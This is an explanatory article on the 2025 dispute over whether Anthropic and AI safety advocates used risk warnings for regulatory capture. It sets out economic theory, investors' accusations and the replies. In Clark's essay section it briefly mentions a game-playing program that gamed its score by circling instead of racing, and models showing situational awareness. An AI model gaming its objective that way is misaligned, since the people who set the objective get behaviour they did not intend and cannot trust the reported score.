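# The regulatory capture accusation against AI safety advocates in 2025, and how they answered it

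## What regulatory capture means and how the 2025 dispute began

Regulatory capture is the shaping of regulation to serve a special interest, often the regulated companies, instead of the public. In 2025, Trump administration officials and some venture capital investors in the United States accused AI safety advocates of using warnings about catastrophic risk to frighten lawmakers into passing rules that large AI companies could afford and startups could not. Their main target was Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. They also accused nonprofits and research groups that work to reduce risks such as AI-assisted weapons, large cyberattacks and the loss of human control over advanced systems. Anthropic and the nonprofits denied the accusation. Economists had been arguing over the idea of regulatory capture for half a century, and the people who invoked it in this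 dispute did not always mean the same thing by it.

### What counts as capture

The theory of regulatory capture goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that established firms often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. Later definitions are broader. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines capture as the process by which special interests affect state intervention of any kind. Read literally, this definition covers nearly all lobbying, so it can't be used to distinguish abuse from ordinary politics.

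Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, set a stricter test. A policy outcome counts as capture only if it runs against the public interest and resulted from industry influence on policymakers. A rule that companies like is therefore not capture if they did nothing to obtain it, or if they lobbied for it and it benefits the public. The test does not depend on sincerity, so a company whose staff believe their own warnings could still capture a regulator.

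The test applies to companies and investors that lobby against AI laws as much as to developers that lobby for them. Most people who complain of capture in AI policy have Stigler's model in mind, which concerned overregulation. Wei and colleagues say capture can also produce weak or absent regulation, and their examples include poor federal policies that override state ones.

Proving that a rule harms the public is likely to be the harder part of any capture accusation. Wei and colleagues asked policy experts what AI regulation should achieve and collected 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but the experts also named innovation, competitiveness, community empowerment and legal certainty, and a single law can serve one of these goals at the expense of another.

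### How a company can gain from its own regulation

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to write safety reports and keep auditors and lawyers on hand, at a cost of $2 million a year whatever the developer's size. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 20% for a startup with $10 million. Economists call the strategy of seeking such a law *raising rivals' costs*. The large company profits from the law if the customers and pricing power it gains from weaker competition are worth more than the $2 million it pays.

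A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may try to get its existing practices written into law. The company would then spend little to comply, while its competitors would have to raise their practices to the same standard.

R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that competition gives AI companies a reason to seek protection from the state. Leadership in generative AI has passed among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023. Existing companies are also better able to lobby for protection because they have already paid to organise politically, while the founders of companies that do not yet exist have no lobbyists. A second motive, according to R Street, is to pre-empt harsher rules by helping to write milder ones. R Street argues from incentives and names no AI law that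 large developers obtained and that then kept out a smaller rival.

There are reasons to doubt that the incentive is strong. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central government regulator for AI, but concedes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for regulatory moats in recent decades. An economist at a US think tank told Wei and colleagues that barriers to entry of this kind do not apply to an industry of billion-dollar training runs. His point is reasonable for companies that plan to train at that scale, since $2 million is 0.2% of $1 billion, but it does not cover a startup with $10 million in revenue. Another interviewee thought in early 2024 that AI developers were not yet seeking moats because they had not managed to commercialise their products, a reason that weakens as revenue grows.

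The mechanism also works only if the law covers the small firm. If legislators exempt companies below a threshold of revenue, spending or training compute, a startup's compliance costs can fall to zero while a large company's stay the same. Much of the later argument over California's law was about whether its threshold really had this effect.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company might want a rule because it would raise rivals' costs, but that does not explain why a legislature would agree to it, since few voters would back a law whose stated purpose was to protect a large company from competition. The economist Bruce Yandle offered an explanation in 1983, when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission.

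Yandle spent part of the 1970s reviewing proposed federal regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but found that many of them already knew it. He was more surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and that some were afraid he would get rid of them. *Bootleggers and Baptists* explains this with the American laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the closures remove their legal competitors for a day. Regulators are content too, because the law is easy to administer. Yandle thought such arrangements succeeded best where a real public concern existed and its "solution" moved money from one group to another.

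The theory does not require the Baptists to be insincere, or to know that the bootleggers exist. Yandle later called it "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. An important limitation here is that finding a bootlegger behind a law does not show that the law is bad. Alcohol may do enough harm on Sundays to justify closing the bars, whoever profits. To support a charge of capture, an accuser must show that the rule itself serves the public badly, as well as that a mixed coalition backed it.

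Applied to AI, the theory leads to two accusations. R Street makes the milder one, that safety advocates' campaigning gives moral cover to companies trying to capture regulators. It says many of the advocates are undoubtedly sincere and that it would be unfair to accuse them of attempting capture themselves. The more serious accusation is that people who warn about AI do so as a business strategy, which requires evidence about their motives. Anthropic is an awkward case for this accusation because its staff give the warnings and its shareholders would collect any gains. In Yandle's terms, the company would have to be both Baptist and bootlegger.

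### Channels of influence

Influence can take many forms besides a lobbyist in a legislator's office. Wei and colleagues sorted them into 15 mechanisms and then held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. One was a group interview, so they spoke to more than 17 people. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and a foundation, most of them in the United States. None worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. For the six channels that experts raised most often, Wei and colleagues give these counts:

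| Channel | What happens | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and which solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby, meet officials and testify | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies influence researchers and think tanks, who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Companies share, withhold or slant what they know | 9 |
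| Status | Policymakers defer to people they see as socially or intellectually above them | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence journalists or what media outlets publish | 7 |

The counts measure how many interviews mentioned a channel, not how much influence industry exerted through it. Two more of the 15 channels are relevant to the 2025 dispute. *Donations* covers money for election campaigns, and *revolving door* covers people who move between industry and government in either direction. Wei and colleagues include venture capital firms among the industry actors who use these channels, so the terms apply to both sides of the dispute.

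Wei and colleagues' findings on outcomes fit poorly with the accusation, at least as of early 2024. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those were the sceptics about moats and training runs. Most did not think that companies had already captured US AI policy. But Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, which is a reason to examine a company's lobbying as well as its executives' public statements.

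### The four principals

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-founded Craft Ventures, was the White House AI and crypto czar, the president's lead adviser on both subjects. He left the post in 2026 for a seat on the president's council of science and technology advisers, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The article discloses that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic.

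Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House policy adviser on AI, had been a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The venture firm invests heavily in AI startups and has been among the most vocal opponents of state AI safety bills.

Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and founded the company with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees. Ingram (2025), in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, describes Jack Clark, another co-founder, as head of policy, the job he previously held at OpenAI. Before that, he was a technology journalist. Both men own part of a company whose value depends on how governments treat its products. Clark does not always predict upheaval. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact*, he forecast economic growth of 3–5%, well below the 20–30% that some enthusiasts expect.

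### From Paris to October 2025

The accusation predates 2025. In a 2023 essay, the investor Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, sorted AI-risk campaigners into "Baptists" and "bootleggers". Wei and colleagues list him among accusers whose claims of capture seem to serve their own interests. The accusation resurfaced in 2024 during the fight over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September.

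On 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance made the regulatory capture accusation the new administration's position. Speaking at the AI Action Summit in Paris, he said that restricting AI development would "unfairly benefit incumbents", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). TIME's *JD Vance Rails Against ‘Excessive’ AI Regulation at Paris Summit* quotes a later passage, in which he said that the loudest demands for regulation very often come from companies that already lead the market. He told the assembled leaders that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, they should ask whether the rules would benefit their people or the incumbent.

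Vance named no company in that passage. His example of a rule that hurts small firms was the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. He said that smaller companies face endless legal costs or the risk of massive fines under it, and that some block European users. The example shows how a fixed cost burdens small firms more than large ones, but it does not show capture, because Vance did not claim that large companies had asked for the GDPR.

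The administration's next fight was over preemption, meaning federal action that overrides or blocks state laws. Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the president's budget bill, and it passed the House. Sacks supported it, as did Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes the measure as the top priority of large established companies including Microsoft and Meta. Their support is hard to square with the claim that big companies want rules and small ones suffer from them, but it fits what most of the experts had feared in 2024.

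Opponents of the moratorium included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee first negotiated a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted certain state laws. The deal collapsed during the voting session. Blackburn then joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and two other senators in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 on 1 July.

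The 99-1 vote is little evidence that senators were worried about catastrophic risk. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that Republican dissenters were concerned about deepfake videos, job losses and infringement of states' rights. Blackburn had raised child safety and privacy. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell cited consumer protection, robocalls and autonomous vehicles. Safety organisations were part of a much broader coalition that defeated the moratorium.

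With the states still free to legislate, Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. The law, which Anthropic had endorsed, requires large frontier developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents. These are companies that train models above a computing threshold set in the statute and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue the year before.

Two weeks later, on 13 October, Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), the essay that set off the open quarrel. It was the text of a speech he had given at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but Clark argued that people who turn on the light in 2025 find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and that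 some people are spending large sums to persuade them otherwise.

Clark argued that computing power had kept producing new capabilities for over a decade, and he saw no technical obstacle ahead. Developers grow these systems more than they design them, so they do not fully understand the result. The systems can also pursue goals in ways their makers did not intend. In 2016, he and Amodei described a game-playing program that learned to drive a boat in circles, crashing and catching fire, because that scored more points than finishing the race. Anthropic's then-new model, Sonnet 4.5, showed more signs of situational awareness, roughly a model's grasp of its own circumstances, than earlier models had. AI tools were also already writing some of the code used to build their successors, though Clark said this was not yet self-improving AI. He added in a preface that his argument does not depend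 on whether the systems are conscious.

His requests were modest compared with the rhetoric. He wanted AI companies to spend less time promoting their own theories of disaster and more time listening to labour groups, social groups and religious leaders. He urged people worried about jobs to demand economic data from the companies, and he urged the public to demand monitoring of mental health and child safety on AI platforms and published details about misaligned systems. He used the words "Force us" for each demand. He did not ask for licences, a pause in development or a new agency, and he did not mention SB 53.

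A suspicious reader could still find support for the accusation in what Clark said. He predicted that a crisis would surely come, said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", and wanted a transparency regime in place beforehand. That can be read as prudence, or as a plan to start with light rules and tighten them when people are scared. He also never said who he meant by "us". That matters because disclosure duties on every developer would be a fixed cost of the kind that raises rivals' costs, while duties on only the largest developers would cost a startup nothing.

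On 14 October, Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Amodei responded for the company in a public statement on 21 October.

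## The case that safety advocacy is a capture strategy

In a two-sentence post on 14 October, Sacks wrote that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Lee (2025) reports in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that the frustration behind the post had been building for months. The post was too short to include evidence, so the case has to come from what Sacks and like-minded investors said before and after.

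### What Sacks and the investors said

Sacks had questioned Anthropic's motives five months earlier on All-In, the podcast he hosts with three other technology investors. Amodei had just forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Sacks told his co-host Jason Calacanis that Anthropic tried to grab headlines with "the most sensationalist version of what could be a legitimate concern", according to a Freedom Bunker article that takes his side. He also cited the company's earlier warning that AI could help people make biological weapons. He agreed that mass unemployment and a superintelligence beyond human control were legitimate worries. But he thought people had hyped them far beyond the evidence, and he suspected "an agenda here that people should be concerned about".

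Sacks therefore disagreed with Anthropic about how large and near the dangers are and why the company talks about them, but he did not say that they are imaginary. The hosts also claimed in that episode that Anthropic's warnings tended to coincide with its fundraising, and they described fear as a way of getting people into power.

After the October post, Sacks denied that the administration was targeting Anthropic. He pointed out that the White House had recently approved the Claude app for government use (Fortune, 2025). He said the company's own political and media strategy had been to present itself as "a foe of the Trump administration" (Axios, *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*, 2025).

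A company that hopes to write federal rules would normally court the officials who make them, but Amodei had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord". Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* reports that he had also stayed away from White House events, including a September dinner for technology chief executives. Sacks's two complaints are compatible only if Anthropic was trying to influence state legislatures or a later administration.

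Several investors shared his view. Andreessen, who had written about AI's bootleggers in 2023, told a story about the Biden administration that the accusers still repeat. Keith Rabois of Khosla Ventures argued that if Anthropic believed its own rhetoric about safety, it could shut down and then lobby. Chamath Palihapitiya, another All-In host, objected to the prospect of fifty state regimes. All three invest in technology companies, and Rabois's firm was an early backer of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. These financial interests are a reason to check their claims, and the same applies to Clark, who owns shares in Anthropic.

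The accusers ran at least five claims together under the name of regulatory capture:

- Anthropic exaggerates the danger for gain.
- The rules it wants would favour incumbents.
- It drives state legislation.
- A small network of donors pays for the alarm.
- The aim is to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify.

A person could accept any one of these and reject the other four, and the evidence for each is different.

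### Exaggeration for gain

The evidence on jobs has changed since Sacks spoke. R Street, a critic of AI safety legislation, cites a Stanford working paper that found a 16% decline in employment among entry-level workers in AI-exposed occupations, while employment of senior workers held steady. It also cites later studies that found smaller effects or none. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated the Stanford work in August 2026 and found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement". Sacks can fairly say that this is far from the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs, but Amodei's forecast runs to 2030, so it is too early to call it wrong.

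The argument from fundraising is weaker. Anthropic closed one funding round in March 2025 and another in September, so a warning in almost any month of that year would have fallen close to a round. The timing would support the argument if the warnings clustered before each round and stopped in between. It's also unclear whether alarm attracts or deters investors, because a technology that might threaten civilisation sounds valuable but also sounds like something governments will restrict.

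Rabois's argument works only if closing Anthropic would reduce the danger. Someone can believe the warnings and still keep the company open if they think other companies would carry on regardless, though a shareholder has a financial interest in thinking so.

To show that the exaggeration is deliberate, an accuser would need evidence that Anthropic's leaders rate the risks lower in private than in public. Internal messages or investor presentations could provide it. Sacks's case on the podcast relied on public statements, which can show that a forecast was extravagant but not that the forecaster did not believe it.

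### Rules that favour incumbents

The accusers can point to some precedents. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recommended an agency that would license AI systems and could revoke those licences. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported that major AI companies quickly endorsed the call for regulation, and described the result as "cozy crony capitalism". A licence is a stronger barrier than a compliance cost because a startup that cannot get one cannot operate. Gizmodo, in an article critical of Sacks, grants that regulatory capture in AI is "a real concern" and notes that in the early 2020s technology companies successfully lobbied state legislatures to pass digital privacy laws that the industry had approved.

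Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss in December 2024 that under Biden-era policy AI startups were "not going to be allowed to exist". He said his team had been warned not to fund them because the government planned to limit the technology to a handful of large companies under its direct control. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative project that monitors technology companies, retells the story and adds Sacks's point that Anthropic has since hired the officials responsible.

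If Andreessen's account is accurate, it is the most direct evidence that anyone in government intended to shut small firms out. But it is one participant's version of private conversations, and it describes what officials planned, not what a company asked them to do. The link to Anthropic is that it later recruited several people who had worked on AI policy for Biden, including Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra. It also employed policy staff with Republican backgrounds. A company might hire former officials to reward them or because few other people know the subject. Evidence that Anthropic lobbied for the alleged plan while those officials were in office would make the accusation much stronger.

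The claim holds only if a rule that Anthropic supported burdens its smaller competitors, and Anthropic gains more from that burden than it pays to comply. The licensing agency Altman proposed might well have met both conditions, but Congress never created it, and the proposal came from OpenAI, not Anthropic. SB 53 requires no licence and places its main duties on developers above a revenue threshold. The accusers must therefore show that the threshold fails to protect startups, or that a light law makes a stricter one more likely.

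The second possibility, that advocates plan to start with light rules and add heavier ones later, gets too little attention. Clark had said that a crisis would give policymakers cover for more ambitious measures. In 2026, Sacks described Amodei's plans for federal testing of AI models as a repackaged version of what Amodei had always wanted. Even so, an accuser would also have to show that the heavier rules harm the public or exclude competitors, since regulating in stages could be sensible if the risks grow in stages.

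### Anthropic and the state laws

The best evidence for Sacks's second sentence is that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly. OpenAI said only after the bill passed that it could "live with it", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei had also publicly opposed the federal moratorium on state AI laws that summer, calling it "too blunt". If the moratorium had survived, California might have been unable to enforce a law like SB 53. Anthropic therefore helped keep states free to legislate, then backed the best-known law that one of them passed.

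"Principally responsible" is a much larger claim. Even if Anthropic had written all of SB 53, that would be one bill among the more than 1,500 AI-related bills that R Street counts in state legislatures in a single year. Sacks could reply that most of those bills are minor and that only the few aimed at frontier developers matter. But SB 53 did not come from Anthropic alone. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, had carried SB 1047 the year before. Anthropic asked for changes to that bill and got many of them, but did not fully endorse it. The company could therefore influence a state bill, but Wiener was already pursuing the subject without its backing. Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium also does not explain the Senate's 99–1 vote against it.

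Sacks also wrote that the frenzy "is damaging" startups. Newsom had signed SB 53 only two weeks earlier, and no startup could break it until it took effect in 2026. Companies may still spend money preparing for a law, and investors may avoid a sector whose rules are uncertain. The White House argued more broadly for the moratorium, saying that a patchwork of state laws would "sow chaos and slow innovation", as quoted in eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation*.

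A patchwork of state laws could hurt startups badly without resulting from capture. A company that sells across the country needs lawyers who understand each state's rules, which is another fixed cost, but Anthropic bears that cost too. To establish capture, Sacks would need to show that Anthropic caused a substantial part of the patchwork and expected to profit from it, and that state law would have looked very different without its lobbying.

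### Donors behind the alarm

Some accusers doubt that concern about AI is spontaneous. In 2025, after Barack Obama shared an article about AI and job losses, Sacks told Republicans that it was part of an influence operation. He attributed the operation to billionaires from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. He said the operation's aim was global governance of AI. He later spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Krishnan asked who was paying for it.

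The evidence for this claim is a set of grants, many from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It is reasonable to ask about large grants from one source, because a single funder can decide which organisations grow, and staff who depend on it may hesitate to contradict it. R Street describes how groups that meet lawmakers repeatedly can make one framing of an issue seem natural and push others aside. It argues that this works best on new technologies, which lawmakers know little about to begin with. A donor who pays for most of those meetings could therefore have influence well beyond the size of the grants.

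Concentrated funding would show capture only if the donors stood to gain from the rules or were acting for companies that did. To show that public alarm is artificial, the accusers would also have to show that it depends on the grants. Surveys make this hard to believe of the public as a whole. R Street cites a Pew poll in which 57% of Americans rated the risks of AI to society as high and only 25% rated its benefits as high. Paid campaigns may have contributed to those numbers, but many people had their own reasons to worry, such as jobs, deepfakes and their children's use of chatbots. It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that donors created much of the organised lobbying about catastrophic risk, as distinct from the public's general unease about AI.

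### Open models as the target

Open-weight models compete with companies that sell access to their own models, often at very low prices. R Street cites the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 as evidence that newcomers can still challenge the leaders. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, let anyone download the model's weights. Rules that outlawed such releases would remove competition that a developer like Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, cannot easily match on price.

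A safety rule could effectively prohibit the business of releasing open models without mentioning them. Suppose a law requires every developer to be able to shut down a dangerous model wherever it is running. A company that runs its model on its own servers can comply, but one that has published the weights cannot, because it has no control over the copies. Accusers therefore look at how a safety rule would affect open releases, as well as whether its supporters say they favour openness.

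The hosts of the All-In podcast described a plan for global control of computing power that would have left two or three companies in the field. It resembles the plan in Andreessen's story, and if it existed, it would have excluded most developers of open models along with everyone else. To support the accusation, the accusers would have to identify a rule that Anthropic or a safety organisation supported and that treats open releases more harshly than closed ones of similar capability. They would also have to show that the difference in treatment serves commercial interests better than it serves safety. That second point is hard to show because published weights cannot be recalled, which could justify different rules.

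### Why good faith may not matter

The entrepreneur Jeffrey Emanuel argued that it makes no difference whether the people at Anthropic and in the safety organisations mean what they say, because sincere and cynical advocacy have the same effect. A law that drives small developers out of business harms them just as much if its supporters were sincere.

R Street's account of advocates as moral cover also implies that capture does not require corruption. R Street argues that even if people in the company share the advocates' fears, the result is the same as if the company had lobbied for the rules directly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues that regulators find it hard not to defer to companies that know more than they do.

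This is the strongest version of the accusation, since testimony about anyone's character cannot refute it. But it abandons much of what Sacks wrote. If motive is irrelevant, "fear-mongering" and "strategy" add nothing to the charge, and the accuser has to identify a rule and show that it does harm. The argument also applies to opponents of AI regulation. If an investor gets a law weakened because he sincerely believes it would destroy American startups, the law is as weak as if he had acted cynically.

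A more serious weakness is that R Street makes its argument "regardless of the actual magnitude of these risks". Whether a rule leaves the public worse off depends on that magnitude. Suppose a rule costs the public $300 million a year by weakening competition and is meant to prevent a disaster that would cost $100 billion. If the rule lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by half a percentage point, it saves $500 million a year on average and is worth having, even if a cynical company lobbied for it. With a reduction of only a tenth of a point, it saves $100 million, so the public loses $200 million a year, however sincere the rule's supporters were. Nobody has reliable figures of this kind for AI, which is why the two sides can disagree about whether the same law is capture.

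### Metcalf on why AI may be prone to capture

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf published "AI Safety and Regulatory Capture" in the journal *AI & Society* in August 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53 and Sacks wrote his post. Metcalf defines capture as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. He observes that researchers, politicians and the public all support safety regulation of AI, and warns that the field has "enormous potential" for capture. He also complains that few writers have described this risk in any detail.

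Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, summarises his reasons as the technical complexity of AI, the high stakes and the concentration of power in a few large companies. Complexity matters because the companies hold much of the information that a regulator needs. R Street gives the example that they could use this advantage to help define the legal categories of developer, so that the costs fall on firms that have no part in the discussions. A revenue threshold is one way to define such a category, and its effect depends on who chose the number and what they knew.

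*Law Proofing the Future* uses the standard argument about concentrated gains to predict that the largest technology companies will shape the rules meant to constrain them. A few companies share the gains from a favourable rule, so each has a reason to pay for lobbyists. The losses are spread across millions of customers, and a customer who loses a few dollars a year has no reason to do the same.

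The speed of AI development makes both problems worse. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that legislators have to guess how a technology will develop and end up writing rules before the questions are settled. Agencies then update their rules slowly, because procedure and litigation make every change expensive. A requirement based on the methods of today's leading companies could remain in force after a newcomer has found a cheaper way to achieve the same safety. This could happen even if the leading companies never asked for the requirement.

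Metcalf concludes that people should be cautious about how they regulate AI safety. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, captured rules could entrench incumbents and create unjust barriers for smaller developers, and the remedies that others have proposed are insufficient or underdeveloped. His argument supports the accusers on one important point, that AI safety rules are unusually easy to turn to private advantage. It does not establish whether Anthropic has done so, because a field prone to capture can still contain laws that nobody has captured.

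R Street draws a stronger conclusion from similar premises. It would leave much of AI governance to competing private bodies, such as insurers and voluntary standards organisations, on the theory that a body with lax standards would lose its credibility and then its customers. R Street offers credit-rating agencies as a model, but they are a poor one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the issuers of mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to securities that later collapsed. Competition was part of the problem, because an issuer could take its business to the most generous agency. Private regulators can be captured too, and a small AI developer might have even less say over their rules than over a state legislature's.

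## How Anthropic, researchers and nonprofits answered

Two of Anthropic's founders answered Sacks mostly by listing what they and the administration agreed on. People outside the company were blunter. One accused Sacks of lying, and another defended Clark but agreed with several of the White House's complaints about the wider AI safety movement.

### Clark's thread and Amodei's statement

Clark replied in a short thread on X, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *AI #138 Part 2*. He wrote that Anthropic served over 300,000 business customers, and that working with startups had taught it that simple rules would help the whole industry, especially if a threshold protected small firms. He compared transparency rules for AI to the labels on food and medicine, and said the federal government was best placed to set them. He said Anthropic had backed SB 53 because it was light and would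 produce evidence for later federal rules. He did not question Sacks's motives, and offered to work with him and his team.

One line in the thread gives the accusation some support. Clark argued that getting the rules right now would make a "reactive, restrictive regulatory approach" less likely, and gave the nuclear industry as his example. R Street lists preventing harsher rules as one motive for capture. But Clark was hardly hiding this aim, since he stated it openly to an official who also wanted to avoid harsh rules.

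A week later, Amodei (2025) published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, complaining of "a recent uptick in inaccurate claims" about the company. He did not name Sacks, and he began by agreeing with Vance that AI policy should maximise the good uses and minimise the harmful ones. Then he listed Anthropic's work with the government. The Defense Department had awarded it a two-year agreement worth $200 million, federal agencies could buy Claude for $1, and Claude ran on classified networks. Anthropic had praised Trump's AI Action Plan, and Amodei had attended an energy summit with the president in Pennsylvania. He answered the complaint that Anthropic had hired Biden's officials by saying that it hired from both parties and that its advisory council included senior people from Trump's first administration.

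Amodei admitted to one disagreement, over the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. He objected that it would have stopped the states from acting without replacing their laws with a federal rule. Anthropic (2025) had taken the same position when it endorsed SB 53 in September, saying it preferred federal rules to a patchwork but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". According to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*, Amodei had also spoken in favour of the administration's relaxed approach to regulation that month.

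Amodei spent much of the statement answering a charge of disloyalty rather than one of regulatory capture. A company can sell software to the Pentagon and still lobby for rules that hurt its rivals. He came closest to addressing the capture charge when he wrote that tens of thousands of startups used Anthropic's products and that "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us".

Amodei's point about Anthropic's startup customers is a good but partial answer. Anthropic loses money if regulation puts a startup that builds on Claude out of business, but it might gain if the startup trains its own large model. The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts that a company will protect its customers and burden its competitors, so having many startup customers does not rule out that strategy. The reply does answer Sacks's accusation that Anthropic was damaging "the startup ecosystem", because far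 more startups use frontier models than train them. Amodei also pointed to SB 53's revenue threshold, and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of it.

### Mowshowitz and Ó hÉigeartaigh

Mowshowitz was much less polite, writing that Sacks's statement was "false on multiple levels at once" and that he could not see how Sacks could fail to know it. He said Anthropic had nothing to do with the origin of the state bills and would have opposed the vast majority of them if asked. He also saw nothing unusual in the number of bills, saying that states always respond to an important new technology with a mass of proposals, many of them terrible, and that companies spend each session fighting them off.

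He also reported that Sacks had praised SB 53 the week before as a good candidate for a national framework. If that is right, it is the fact in his reply that is most awkward for Sacks, because SB 53 is the main state law that Anthropic supported. Sacks could say that he accepted the bill's content and objected only to fifty states each writing their own. His position would then be consistent, but he would still approve of the one law he could cite against Anthropic.

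Mowshowitz claimed to know what Sacks privately believed, but he had no private evidence and did not show that Sacks was lying. Sacks had likewise claimed, without private evidence, to know what Clark privately believed. Mowshowitz also conceded that the worry about startups was "not quite completely fabricated", since a future accumulation of state laws could hurt them, though he expected such laws to come from people outside the safety movement.

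Mowshowitz believes AI may kill everyone, so he is not a neutral judge of people who warn about it, but he has also criticized Anthropic. He said the company had been "mostly deeply disappointing" to people trying to pass AI bills, and he blamed it for sometimes annoying the White House without getting better policy in return.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk and governance, at first responded in the same tone. In posts that Mowshowitz quotes, he said nobody would publish something that "sounds as batshit to normies as this essay does" unless they believed it. After Krishnan posted a longer and calmer criticism of AI safety organisations, Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed with parts of it.

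Krishnan had written that these organisations employed smart people who did good technical work but lacked humility about their own biases. He asked how many of their staff put the chance that AI ends in catastrophe, known as "p(doom)", below 10%. He also asked how often they spoke to people who use or sell AI, or to sceptics such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology. As a cautionary tale, he imagined somebody studying Google's search algorithm in 1997, deciding that it could help people make biological weapons, and having it stopped.

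Ó hÉigeartaigh granted that parts of the safety movement had relied too heavily on very short timelines and very high estimates of doom. He agreed that its forecasting had sometimes drawn on too narrow a range of expertise, and that work like Narayanan and Kapoor's deserved engagement. He was also partly sympathetic on open models. Most relevant to the capture accusation, he conceded that AI safety advocates had lobbied and been influential, "particularly on the previous administration", and that some might say they had been too influential.

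He disputed Krishnan's explanation that safety advocates were angry because they were bitter about losing power. He said they were afraid of a catastrophe, and that the real disagreement was between people who expect AI to remain a normal technology and people who expect superintelligence.

Mowshowitz conceded less to Krishnan. He accepted that more varied opinions would improve forecasting and advocacy, but he thought 10% was an exceptionally low estimate of the danger and saw no reason why people who held it would want to work at a safety organisation. He admitted that superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had estimated much lower risks and longer timelines than he did. He called their results nonsense but accepted that they should count somewhat against his view. He answered the search-engine story by saying that almost nobody had raised such an alarm in 1997,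 while many people had worried about AI long before it worked. He had a point, although the number of worried people is better evidence about whether Anthropic invented the fear than about whether the fear is correct.

### Defenders with and without a stake

Samuel Hammond, an economist who works on technology policy, asked Sacks whether he had considered that Clark was "simply being sincere". An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that it was "obvious they are sincere". Roon's opinion carries some weight because he works for Anthropic's main competitor, which would be among the companies harmed if Anthropic were using fear to gain a commercial advantage.

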